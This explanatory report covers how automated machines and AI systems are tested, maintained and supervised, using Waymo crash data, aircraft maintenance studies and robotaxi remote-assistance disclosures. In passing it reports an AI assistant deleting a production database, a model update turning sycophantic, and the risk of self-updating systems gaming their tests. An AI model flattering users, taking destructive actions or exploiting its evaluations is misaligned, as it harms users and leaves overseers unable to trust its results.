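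The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That makes it suitable for measuring how Waymo changes current road safety, but not for showing that its cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says it can't calculate a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo also compared insurance claims in a study of 25 million miles with the insurer Swiss Re. Its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, so limiting the comparison to newer cars made little difference.

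The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, did a separate analysis. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 crashes serious enough for a typical driver to tell the police, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. That was 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. Injury crashes were down 81%, close to Waymo's own figure. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where there was less data, the rate was 4% higher than for people.

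The IIHS researchers had to judge from each report whether a person would have called the police, so their total depends partly on those judgements. They could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo published its driverless mileage.

Together, these results are good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the streets where they have driven. The results do not apply to other companies' cars or to different conditions. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and Waymo says that none of the cities in the comparison gets much snow.

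### Why a count needs miles and a margin of error

Before companies removed the driver, California's disengagement reports were one of the few public records of how their test cars performed. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) explains that a disengagement can begin with a warning from the car or with a test driver who decides to take over. Pan and colleagues took their 479 disengagements from a public collection that *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes. For each company, they assumed that

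expected disengagements in month t = miles driven × exp(α + βt)

where α sets the starting rate and β determines how fast the rate changes. The intervals below follow from their published results.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
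| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because it drove about 2.7 million miles. Pony AI had the fewest disengagements, but it drove only about 190,000 miles, and its rate was nearly three times Waymo's.

Such rates are less certain when events cluster. If one faulty map causes ten disengagements in an afternoon, they provide little more information than one would. The usual formula for the margin of error assumes that events are independent, in which case monthly counts should vary by a predictable amount. Waymo's counts had about twice the expected variance, and Pony AI's three times. Pan and colleagues therefore multiplied each standard error by the square root of the ratio of actual to expected variance, which raised Waymo's from 0.011 to 0.016. The slight fall in Waymo's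 estimated disengagement rate is well within the wider margin of error, so the rate may not have changed.

The correction widens the margin but doesn't explain the clusters, which could come from new routes or a changed fleet. A falling disengagement rate doesn't prove that a car has improved. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that drivers may intervene less as they come to trust a car, even if its software stays the same. If a test driver doesn't notice that the car is doing something dangerous, the record may show no disengagement.

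### Accelerated testing and simulation

Engineers can save time by making a test harder than normal use. For a ball bearing, 1,000 hours at double load can replace 8,000 hours at normal load. This works only if the bearing wears out in the same way as it would in normal use. If the extra load overheats the grease and the bearing seizes, the test has produced a failure that might never happen in normal use.

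Pan and colleagues describe three ways to accelerate tests of AI systems: run more tasks, supply more difficult inputs, or make the surroundings worse, for example with bad weather or broken software tools. Suppose glare affects 1% of the warehouse robot's tasks. A random test of 1,000 tasks would include only about ten with glare. If engineers instead run 1,000 tasks with glare and 20 fail, they can estimate how much glare contributes to the overall failure rate:

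0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002

or one failure in 5,000 tasks. The estimate depends on knowing how often glare occurs. If it affects 5% of tasks in summer, its contribution is five times as high. Engineers who don't know the frequency can still use the test to find faults, but not to estimate a failure rate.

Simulation lets engineers test software in situations that would be too rare or dangerous to stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what would have happened if its software had replaced one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulations like this provide evidence about fatal crashes without waiting for more to happen. However, this one covered only crashes that human drivers had, so it could miss other kinds that the software may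 cause.

Cheap computers have made very long simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that judges the results are correct. If a simulated camera never produces glare, a billion simulated tasks will not show how glare affects the robot.

### Safety cases and standards

Since no single test is enough, developers of dangerous machines often write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the warehouse robot, the main claim might be that it is safe enough to work around staff in one named building. Supporting claims would cover detecting people, stopping in time and keeping the brakes in good condition. The developers would attach evidence to each claim, such as the FMEA and the results of braking tests, and state their assumptions.

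A safety case makes gaps easier to find, but only if someone looks for them. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A safety case therefore needs critical reviewers who are free to reject it.

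International standards specify much of the work behind such arguments. *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011) describes how the control-system standard IEC 61508 quantifies risk and reduces it until it is acceptable, instead of trying to find and fix everything that could go wrong. The standard has four levels of required reliability. For functions in continuous use, the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and the highest requires fewer than one in 100 million.

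By the rule of three, showing the highest level through testing would take 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at this level but acknowledges how hard it is to show such reliability that way. In practice, the standard relies heavily on stricter development methods for the higher levels. Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that engineers who used the standard still disagreed about what reliability they could claim from using those methods.

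ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles and covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a camera that sends corrupted images. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when low sun keeps a working camera and vision model from detecting a pedestrian. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for a self-driving vehicle should address, including its trained models and the absence of a driver who could take over. Meeting these standards is evidence of careful work, but it does not show how often a particular vehicle will fail.

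### When a change invalidates the evidence

Every calculation in this section assumes that the machine in use is the same as the one the engineers tested. Suppose a warehouse robot has completed 3,000 tasks without a failure, and its maker then retrains the vision model. The bound of one failure in 1,000 applies only to the old version. How much of the evidence applies to the new version depends on how similar the two are, which is hard to establish for a retrained model without more tests. Evidence about the brakes remains valid if the new model doesn't make the robot drive faster or brake more often.

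A change outside the machine can have the same effect. An AI agent that has booked 3,000 deliveries correctly may get the next one wrong because the carrier's website now puts the month before the day. The model hasn't changed, but the tests used the old version of the website. Pan and colleagues therefore want developers to record the exact version of the model, instructions and tools used to produce each result.

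Waymo's crash record combines many software releases. Waymo explains that splitting the miles by release would leave too few for firm comparisons, and that it assesses each release separately before putting it on the road. The combined rate is therefore an average over past versions, weighted toward recent ones, and a bad release might not show up in it. Waymo's cars average about three airbag crashes in ten million miles. A release that doubled the rate would average about six over that distance, but a release with the usual rate would still have roughly a 7% chance of six or more. Crashes that seriously injure or kill someone average one in about 90 million miles, so a doubled rate could go unnoticed until long after the next release had replaced the software.

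## Why do automated machines need maintenance?

The tests on the warehouse robot's brakes are valid only while the brakes remain in the condition they were in when tested. Over time, the brake pads wear down, dust settles on the scanner, and the computers the robot communicates with get new software. Maintenance keeps a machine close to the condition in which engineers tested it, or restores it to that state after a failure.

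Maintenance cannot make a machine more reliable than its design and manufacture allow, according to *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a United Airlines study for the US Department of Defense. A gearbox that is too weak for its load will keep failing until someone redesigns it, however often a technician greases it.

Maintenance also determines how long each failure lasts. Suppose two robots each have an MTBF of 100 hours, but one takes an hour to repair and the other takes ten. The first is available 100/101 = 99.0% of the time and the second 100/110 = 90.9%. In a year of round-the-clock work, the first is out of service for 87 hours and the second for 796. With ten-hour repairs, the second robot would need an MTBF of 1,000 hours to match the first.

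### Repair, replace by age or replace by condition

The simplest policy is to wait until a part fails and then repair it. WBDG, an online guide to building design and upkeep, recommends this for equipment whose failure would not affect safety, security, operations or long-term costs. The policy suits a cooling fan with a spare beside it, but not a robot's only brake.

Under the second policy, technicians replace or overhaul a part at a fixed age. Manufacturers set such limits for some parts whose failure would be dangerous and come without visible warning. To set a limit, they test sample parts until failure and divide the average life by a large safety factor, sometimes three or four, according to Nowlan and Heap.

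The third policy is to inspect the part regularly and replace it only when it shows signs of failing. Nowlan and Heap describe a check on a jet engine whose turbine contained a ring of 24 bolts. Broken bolts stayed trapped inside, so a mechanic had the fan turned slowly by hand and listened at the back for rattling. The engine could stay in service with three or fewer broken bolts, but needed an internal inspection within 75 hours if there were four or more.

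Inspections can prevent a failure only if the damage is detectable, engineers can say how much of it is too much, and the time from that point to failure is reasonably predictable. Engineers can inspect a crack several times if it takes 500 hours to grow from visible to dangerous, but they have no time to inspect a chip that burns out in a millisecond.

Backups need a separate kind of check, because a backup can fail without anyone noticing. If it fails at a constant rate λ and someone tests it every T hours, the share of time it is out of action is about

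λ × T / 2

because a failure goes unnoticed for half an interval on average. A second brake that fails once in 100,000 hours would be useless 4.4% of the time with yearly tests, but only 0.4% of the time with monthly tests.

### Six patterns of failure with age

Airlines once overhauled most components at fixed ages because they believed older parts were more likely to fail. United Airlines tested this by using its own records to calculate how each type of component's chance of failure changed with time since manufacture, overhaul or repair. Nowlan and Heap sorted the results into six patterns in their 1978 report. The shares of components below come from the Whole Building Design Guide (WBDG) and match the figures that are legible in scans of the report.

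| Pattern | Share of component types |
|---|---|
| High at first, then low, then rising (the bathtub curve) | 4% |
| Steady, then rising sharply | 2% |
| Rising slowly throughout | 5% |
| Low when new, then quickly levelling off | 7% |
| Constant | 14% |
| High at first, then constant or rising very slowly | 68% |

Only 6% of the component types had a clear age at which they wore out, and 89% had no wear-out stage at all.

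These percentages are shares of component types, as ReliaMag's *The Six Failure Patterns* points out. People often misread them, and both WBDG and a NASA maintenance guide (2008) describe them as shares of all failures. The last row means that 68% of component types were most likely to fail soon after installation, even if few components of those types actually did. It does not mean that 68% of components failed early, or that 68% of failures were early.

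The shares also depend heavily on the equipment. In Reliabilityweb's *US Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*, Navy analyst Tim Allen compares results for 52 types of submarine component with those of earlier studies. The table combines his figures with WBDG's. Its last column overlaps with the others.

| Equipment | Clear wear-out age | Slow, steady rise | Little or no lasting rise | High early failure rate |
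|---|---|---|---|---|
| United's aircraft | 6% | 5% | 89% | 72% |
| Aircraft, Swedish study, 1973 | 4% | 4% | 92% | 69% |
| US Navy surface ships | 20% | 3% | 77% | 32% |
| US Navy submarines | 12% | 17% | 71% | 8% |

Allen suggests that submarines have so few early failures on record because the Navy tests them at length before they enter service, and its reporting system leaves out failures during those tests. The failure pattern analysts find also depends on which repairs they count. One submarine component had a rubber bladder that began to fail much more often at 133 months. Allen saw this clearly when he counted every repair that renewed the component, but he saw a gentle rise when he counted only scheduled overhauls.

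The share of a robot's parts that follow the early-failure pattern may therefore differ from 68%. Nowlan and Heap found clear wear-out ages mostly in simple parts subject to friction or fatigue, such as tyres and brake pads. A robot's gears and moving cables are more like those parts than like aircraft electronics. But in all four studies, most component types had no clear wear-out age, so an owner needs evidence before assuming that a particular part has one.

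### When replacement doesn't help

The three hypothetical actuators from the section on robot breakdowns all have a characteristic life of 20,000 hours, but their Weibull shapes differ. Suppose one of them has run for 8,000 hours and its owner is deciding whether to replace it with a new one.

| Shape | Old actuator fails in the next 2,000 hours | New actuator fails in its first 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
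| 0.5 (early failures) | 7.2% | 27.1% |
| 1 (constant rate) | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 3 (wear) | 5.9% | 0.1% |

Replacing the actuator greatly reduces the risk of failure if it becomes more likely to fail with age, makes no difference if its failure rate is constant, and nearly quadruples the risk if it is most likely to fail when new.

Even when a component fails more often as it ages, replacing it before it fails may cost more than it saves. Nowlan and Heap give figures for a Boeing 737 engine whose failure rate rose gradually with age. The table shows the projected effects of different age limits over a million hours of operation.

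| Age limit for overhaul | Failures | Total visits to the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 552 | 552 |
| 3,000 hours | 487 | 593 |
| 2,000 hours | 416 | 718 |
| 1,000 hours | 368 | 1,193 |

A limit of 2,000 hours would prevent 136 failures, but it would send 302 working engines to the workshop. Excluding the cost of delayed flights, the limit would save money only if a scheduled overhaul cost less than 45% as much as repairing a failed engine.

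Overhauls can also introduce new faults. A technician may leave a connector loose, trap dirt in a bearing or fit a defective part. In May 1979 an engine came off an American Airlines DC-10 during take-off from Chicago, and 273 people died. US investigators traced the accident to a crack made during maintenance, when mechanics used a forklift truck to remove the engine and its mounting as one unit. An overhaul may also fail to make a machine more reliable. Allen describes a submarine air dryer that failed more often as it aged, and past overhauls had made little difference.

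Airlines responded by scheduling far fewer overhauls. The first maintenance programme for the Douglas DC-8 listed 339 components for overhaul at fixed ages, while the later DC-10's listed seven. Nowlan and Heap report that reliability did not suffer. They helped develop the new approach, so they were not neutral, but the Navy independently reached similar conclusions. After Allen's group found no link between age and failure in the hydraulic cylinders of some torpedo tubes, the Navy stopped replacing the cylinders every 160 months. Regular pressure and timing tests could detect a weakening cylinder early enough, and the change avoided $2.3 million in costs.

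### Looking after a robot

Robot manuals combine all these policies. Schneider Electric's *Maintenance Plan* calls for cleaning the robot and looking for bent or missing parts every week or 150 hours, and for checking the bolts on moving parts and looking for deposits around the gearbox seals every three months or 1,000 hours. For one large arm, Yaskawa specifies topping up the gear grease every 6,000 hours and replacing it every 12,000. Replacing the grease also removes metal particles worn off the gears.

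Cables inside a robot arm are hard to inspect, so manufacturers often set an age limit for them. Yaskawa requires the internal wiring harness of one arm to be replaced at 24,000 hours, which is 2.7 years of continuous work or 12 years of single-shift work. ABB's *Product manual* (2022) for a small arm calls for replacing some parts when they crack or approach their life limit, whichever comes first. It recommends more frequent inspections if the surroundings are dirty or the robot's movements bend its cables sharply.

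Many arms also contain a small battery that preserves the joint-position data while the power is off. An ABB *Maintenance schedule* gives this battery a typical life of 36 months if the robot is off two days a week, but 18 months if it is off 16 hours a day. A robot that works less can need a new battery sooner. If the battery runs out, or if a technician unplugs an encoder in the wrong order, the robot loses its zero positions. Someone then has to move each joint to a known mark and store the position again before the robot can work accurately.

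Cameras and other sensors also need maintenance. A technician wipes the lens with a cloth that won't scratch it, then has the robot touch several marks at known positions. If it misses all of them by the same few millimetres, the camera has probably moved and needs recalibrating. If the error changes when a joint reverses, a worn gearbox is more likely, and recalibration would only hide the problem.

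Manufacturers recommend these intervals, and they also sell parts and service. *About Overhaul*, from another robot manual, calls its 24,000-hour limit for the robot's body a "rule of thumb". Owners can improve on such rules by recording the condition of every part they remove. If the old cables always look new at 24,000 hours, the interval may be too short for that job.

Whether a repair takes an hour or two weeks often depends on whether a spare part is in stock. Suppose a company runs 100 of the 30-actuator robots for 2,000 hours a year. It should expect about 300 actuator failures a year, or 11 or 12 in the two weeks it takes to get new ones. If it starts each two-week period with 12 spares, it will run short more than a third of the time because the number of failures varies randomly. It needs 17 to be 95% sure of having enough.

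### Looking after software and models

Software needs maintenance even though it doesn't wear out, because its surroundings change. When someone finds a security flaw in a program, every computer with that program needs a patch. When a supplier renames a field in its online catalogue, the purchasing agent that reads the catalogue stops finding prices. When a company replaces a procedure, someone has to delete the old one from the documents its AI assistant searches. Pan and colleagues list a sudden increase in tool errors and unusually long sequences of actions as signs that one of an agent's tools has changed.

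Trained models make maintenance harder because they mix all their inputs, so changing one input can alter the weight given to every other. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google called this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose engineers let a casting robot act only when its vision model is at least 90% confident. After the model is retrained, a 90% score may correspond to a different error rate, so the same threshold may let through more mistakes.

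Models can also get worse even when nobody changes them, usually because of distribution shift. Vela and colleagues tested this in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), using four common types of model and 32 datasets from areas such as health care, finance, transport and weather. Performance declined over time in 91% of the cases. Some models declined gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then got worse abruptly. The 91% figure covers only models that nobody retrained, and it doesn't measure how large the declines were. The study also predates today's large language models.

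Someone has to keep checking answers to notice such a decline. The earlier vision model's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.2% when a new supplier sent more oily castings. If a worker checks 100 random results a day and raises an alarm at five or more errors, this drop has about a 95% chance of triggering an alarm on the first day. When accuracy hasn't dropped, the same rule gives a false alarm about once in 11 weeks. A lower threshold would catch smaller changes but cause more false alarms. Pan and colleagues recommend choosing a method by weighing the consequences of false alarms against those of late detection.

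Retraining on recent examples may fix the decline. It can also turn right answers into wrong ones, so engineers compare the old and new models on the same test cases. Suppose the old model gets 20 of 1,000 images wrong and the new one gets 15 wrong. If the old model got ten of those 15 right, and all ten show castings from one supplier, the update has made the robot worse with that supplier's castings even though it makes fewer mistakes overall.

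Such tests can miss problems they don't measure. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, then began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too flattering. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its automated tests and a trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

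A service can also get worse without any change to the model. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic describes faults in the systems that run its Claude models. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's regular evaluations didn't show the decline users were reporting, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes.

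Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and each describes a single incident, so they don't show how often updates go wrong. But in both cases, people noticed a problem that the automated tests had missed.

### How fixing failures makes a machine more reliable

A repair restores one machine, but to make the next failure less likely, someone also has to find out why the part failed and change the design, the program or the maintenance schedule. Engineers call this process a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS).

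Suppose a warehouse robot stops beside a loading door. An operator records the time, the software version and how long the robot had been running. An engineer finds that sunlight blinded the scanner and that nine similar stops happened at the same door. The company fits hoods over the scanners, first on a few robots and then on all of them. It then compares stops per hour before and after, because a plausible fix may not work or may cause a new problem.

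Nowlan and Heap describe a similar sequence after an aircraft has a serious failure that nobody expected. Mechanics start a special inspection to prevent another failure while engineers redesign the part. Once the new part has proved reliable across the fleet, the airline drops the inspection.

Repeating this loop produces reliability growth. Suppose a robot has three systematic faults. The first causes a failure every 50 hours, the second every 500 and the third every 5,000, so the robot's MTBF is about 45 hours. Fixing the first fault raises the MTBF to about 455 hours, and fixing the second raises it to 5,000. But each fault takes about ten times as long to appear as the one before, so progress slows.

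In 1964 James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, found that the total number of failures during development often followed a simple curve:

N(t) = K × t^β

where t is the total running time, K sets the scale, and β below 1 means that the machine is improving. If β is 0.6, ten times as much running time produces only about four times as many failures, and the current MTBF rises about 2.5 times.

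Pan and colleagues apply the same loop to AI systems and treat retraining, a changed instruction or a tighter permission as a repair. They want each failure record to include the system's version and how much it had been used, for example in hours of work or calls to tools. Public collections of AI incidents mostly lack these details, so they can't show whether a repair reduced the failure rate.

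### Predictive maintenance and automatic repair

Predictive maintenance uses continuous measurements to estimate when a part will fail. ABB sells such a service for its robots. The service compares a robot's speed, acceleration and gearbox wear with data from other ABB robots to estimate how likely a fault is and when it will occur. ABB says this reduces downtime, but the claim comes from its own announcement, not an independent trial.

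False alarms are a serious problem because few parts are about to fail at any given moment. Suppose two of 1,000 gearboxes will fail next month. A monitor that detects 90% of failing gearboxes and wrongly flags 2% of healthy ones will produce about 22 alarms, of which only about two are real. If technicians replace every flagged gearbox, they will throw away 20 good ones and risk early failures in those 20 robots. It makes more sense to inspect flagged gearboxes first, for instance by testing their grease for metal.

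The monitoring equipment also needs maintenance. If each of a robot's 30 joints has a vibration sensor with an MTBF of 100,000 hours, a sensor will fail about every 3,300 hours. A broken sensor that shows no vibration looks the same as a working sensor on a healthy gearbox, so someone has to test the sensors.

Accident investigations provide some independent evidence of the limits of monitoring. In April 2016 the main rotor came off an Airbus EC225 helicopter near Turøy in Norway, killing all 13 people on board. Norwegian investigators reported in 2018 that a fatigue crack had grown through a gear in the main gearbox. Neither the particle detectors nor the vibration monitoring gave a warning, because the crack spread mostly below the surface and shed few metal particles. The Navy's pressure tests, by contrast, worked because its cylinders usually leaked before they failed.

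There is little evidence on the overall results of predictive maintenance. In *Military Readiness* (2022), the US Government Accountability Office found that the armed services had made limited progress in adopting it and did not consistently track its results. Predictive maintenance is useful for some parts with measurable warning signs, but manufacturers have not published enough evidence to support claims about savings across a whole fleet of robots.

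Machines already carry out some simple repairs. A watchdog restarts a frozen computer, and an update system can return to the previous version if a new one keeps crashing. In 2025 the Chinese company UBTech showed a humanoid robot changing its own battery. The machine doesn't need to diagnose the fault in these cases, because a restart or a fresh battery is the right response to many faults.

Diagnosis is harder. In *ITBench* (2025), Jha and colleagues tested AI agents on realistic faults in computer services, and the agents resolved 13.8% of them. Newer models probably do better. Pan and colleagues cite more recent studies in which monitoring an agent's actions made it possible to return quickly to an earlier state, but it was still hard to tell from the records what had gone wrong and where. They want independent tests of each change an AI system makes to itself, because an update can raise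 a score just by exploiting a weakness in the test.

Physical repairs are also difficult for robots. To replace a worn elbow gearbox, a repair robot would have to support the arm, undo tight or corroded bolts, reconnect fragile cables and recalibrate the joint. There seems to be no published independent trial of robots doing this across a working fleet. Such a trial would also have to count the repair robots' own breakdowns, because their gears, cables and cameras need the same upkeep.

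## What do human supervisors do?

Machines need people while they are running as well as when they are stopped for repairs, such as a gearbox replacement. Supervisors give them work, help them past obstacles and shut them down.

The engineer Thomas Sheridan called this work supervisory control. In *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control* (1992), he described people giving a computer occasional instructions and continually receiving information from it, while the computer controls the machine through sensors and motors. The person who tells the casting robot which tray to fill is a supervisor in this sense, while the controller corrects the arm's joint angles many times a second without human input.

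The idea came from 1960s research on operating robot arms on the Moon from Earth. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to get there and back, so an operator who steered the arm directly had to make a small movement and wait to see the result before making the next. William Ferrell and Sheridan proposed sending the arm a short-term goal and letting a computer on the Moon work out the movements.

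### Five jobs

Sheridan divided the supervisor's role into planning, teaching the computer, monitoring it, intervening and learning from experience. His list is more useful for robots and AI systems in daily use if it separates two kinds of intervention and includes responsibility.

Human supervisors have to set the machine's goals and limits. A warehouse manager decides which shelves a robot should fetch and how fast it may travel near people. Regulators also set limits. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November because they kept driving into active construction zones.

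Human supervisors monitor the machine to check whether it is still doing what it should. When it meets a situation its program can't handle, such as a blocked aisle, they resolve it. If something goes badly wrong, they have to stop the machine or recover it, for instance by pressing the emergency stop or towing a stranded car.

A person or company also has to accept responsibility for what the machine does, as Air Canada had to for its chatbot.

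Different people often do these jobs. A remote assistant who helps a robotaxi around a parked lorry didn't choose the car's speed limits and can't inspect its brakes, so it would be unreasonable to hold the assistant responsible for everything the car does.

### When does a person get involved?

Supervision also varies in its timing.

| Form | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous watching | A test driver sits ready to take the wheel | It takes a lot of staff time, and attention fades |
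| Help on request | A robotaxi sends a question to a control room | The machine won't ask about a problem it hasn't detected |
| Approval before action | An accountant confirms each payment an AI agent prepares | Work stops until the person answers |
| Review afterwards | A manager checks a sample of last week's decisions | The harm may already have happened |

The right kind of supervision depends largely on how quickly a mistake does harm and whether anyone can undo it. Reviewing actions afterwards is adequate for an agent that sorts photographs into folders, because someone can move them back. It would not have protected the production database that Replit's assistant deleted, but requiring approval before the deletion might have.

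Companies usually combine several forms of human supervision. Tesla's remote staff, for example, answer requests from its robotaxis, and the company audits a selection of those sessions every week.

### A request from a robotaxi

In February and March 2026, seven developers of self-driving vehicles, including Aurora (2026) and Motional, answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey about the staff who assist their vehicles remotely. Motional described in its letter what happens during a request for assistance.

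Suppose a Motional car reaches a pick-up area where unusual traffic controls make it unclear how to proceed. The car stops and requests help, sending information about the situation and a proposed plan. An agent in Las Vegas sees the street through the car's outside cameras and sensors but can't access cameras or microphones in the cabin. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage, but can't steer, brake or accelerate. The car checks its surroundings again before moving and stays stopped if something is in the way. If the connection drops, it comes to a controlled stop or remains stopped. If the agent can't solve the problem, Motional may send someone to the car.

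Waymo told Markey that its cars can keep driving and making their own decisions while they wait for an agent to answer a request, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests before the agent answers. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Some requests are minor, such as whether the cabin is clean. For others, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle, which the car can reject or delay taking. In one of Waymo's examples, the car waited to take the suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

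### A request from a warehouse robot

The hypothetical warehouse robot that carries loaded shelves might send a request when a roll of plastic wrap has fallen across an aisle. The robot stops when its laser scanner detects the roll, and it sends the request if the roll is still there after 30 seconds and the map shows no other route.

An operator at a desk sees the camera image, the robot's position and its planned route. The operator may tell the robot to pass slowly on the left, send it back with its load or ask a nearby worker to pick up the wrap. But the operator should not be able to switch off the scanner, because the camera might not show a person crouching behind a shelf.

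While the robot waits for a supervisor's answer, it stands with its brakes on, which blocks the aisle and delays some orders. A robotaxi waiting in a traffic lane needs an answer sooner because it can hold up an ambulance.

### Advice and remote driving

Motional's and Waymo's agents give advice while the vehicle's software drives. In direct remote driving, a person controls the steering, brakes and speed from a distance, so any lag in the connection delays their reaction. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the seven companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 miles per hour travels four metres in that time.

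Tesla allows direct remote driving as a last resort, to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. Its staff can take control only when the car is stationary or barely moving, and the software limits them to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a more restricted tool for getting a stopped car off a fast road. A human agent can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

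Markey's office also criticised the delays at companies whose remote agents only give advice. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo's was about 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 from the Philippines, where about half its agents work. This criticism seems weaker, because an agent needs seconds to look at a scene and answer, so another tenth of a second makes little difference. The companies also design their vehicles to avoid collisions without help.

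Wrong advice is a more serious concern. All seven companies claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. A car can check for itself whether a path is clear, but if it relies on a person to interpret a sign or signal, it may have no good basis for rejecting the answer.

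### How many people does a fleet need?

If N robots each send r requests an hour, and each request takes s hours of a person's time, the average number of people busy is

N × r × s

If 100 robots each ask for help every two hours, their supervisors receive 50 requests an hour. At three minutes per request, that is 150 minutes of work an hour, which keeps 2.5 people busy on average.

Three people would not be enough to provide good service, because requests come in bunches. The table uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and vary in length around the three-minute average.

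| People on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait, all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 4.2 minutes |
| 4 | 32% | 38 seconds |
| 5 | 13% | 9 seconds |

Filling one seat 24 hours a day, seven days a week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week each, not counting holidays and sick leave. Five seats require at least 21 employees.

If all 100 robots request help at once, perhaps because the warehouse lights have gone out, they create 300 minutes of work. Finishing it in ten minutes would take at least 30 people. The five people on duty would need an hour, and the last robots would wait for most of it.

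The averages don't apply here because the power cut makes many robots need help at the same time. Keeping 30 seats filled around the clock would take at least 126 employees, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. A company can instead arrange for extra staff at short notice, send one answer to many machines or take some machines out of service. Zoox, a robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary.

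### What the companies disclose

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one agent for every 43 cars, although not every car is on the road at once. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week. Since Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, its agents had at most about 106 seconds per ride on average. They presumably worked much less than that on each ride, because they were waiting for some of their shift and the 70 included the team that deals with collisions and emergency services.

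The staffing figure may be out of date. Popa reports that by November Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week on surface streets alone, and an earlier recall had covered 3,871 vehicles.

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its staff intervene. Waymo wrote that it had materially reduced requests per mile, but it keeps that rate and its ratio of agents to cars confidential. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in early 2026. These figures are shares, so they don't show whether the total number of interactions fell.

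May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, objected that companies measure request rates differently and that comparisons could mislead. The objection is partly fair, because Waymo's count includes requests that its cars resolve by themselves. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan. Reporting those changes per 1,000 miles, under a common definition, would avoid much of this problem. Without request rates, outsiders can't do the staffing calculation for any of these fleets.

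### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for a human agent to confirm that they could proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a surge in these requests created a backlog.

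Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with California's utilities regulator that some traffic signals were out by noon without causing its cars notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and answers took longer. Some cars waited for answers at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. The total includes some stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic, so it overstates how often cars were stuck waiting for an agent at a dark signal. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car.

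SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled during the event. Both seem to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars, which was little more than half as large.

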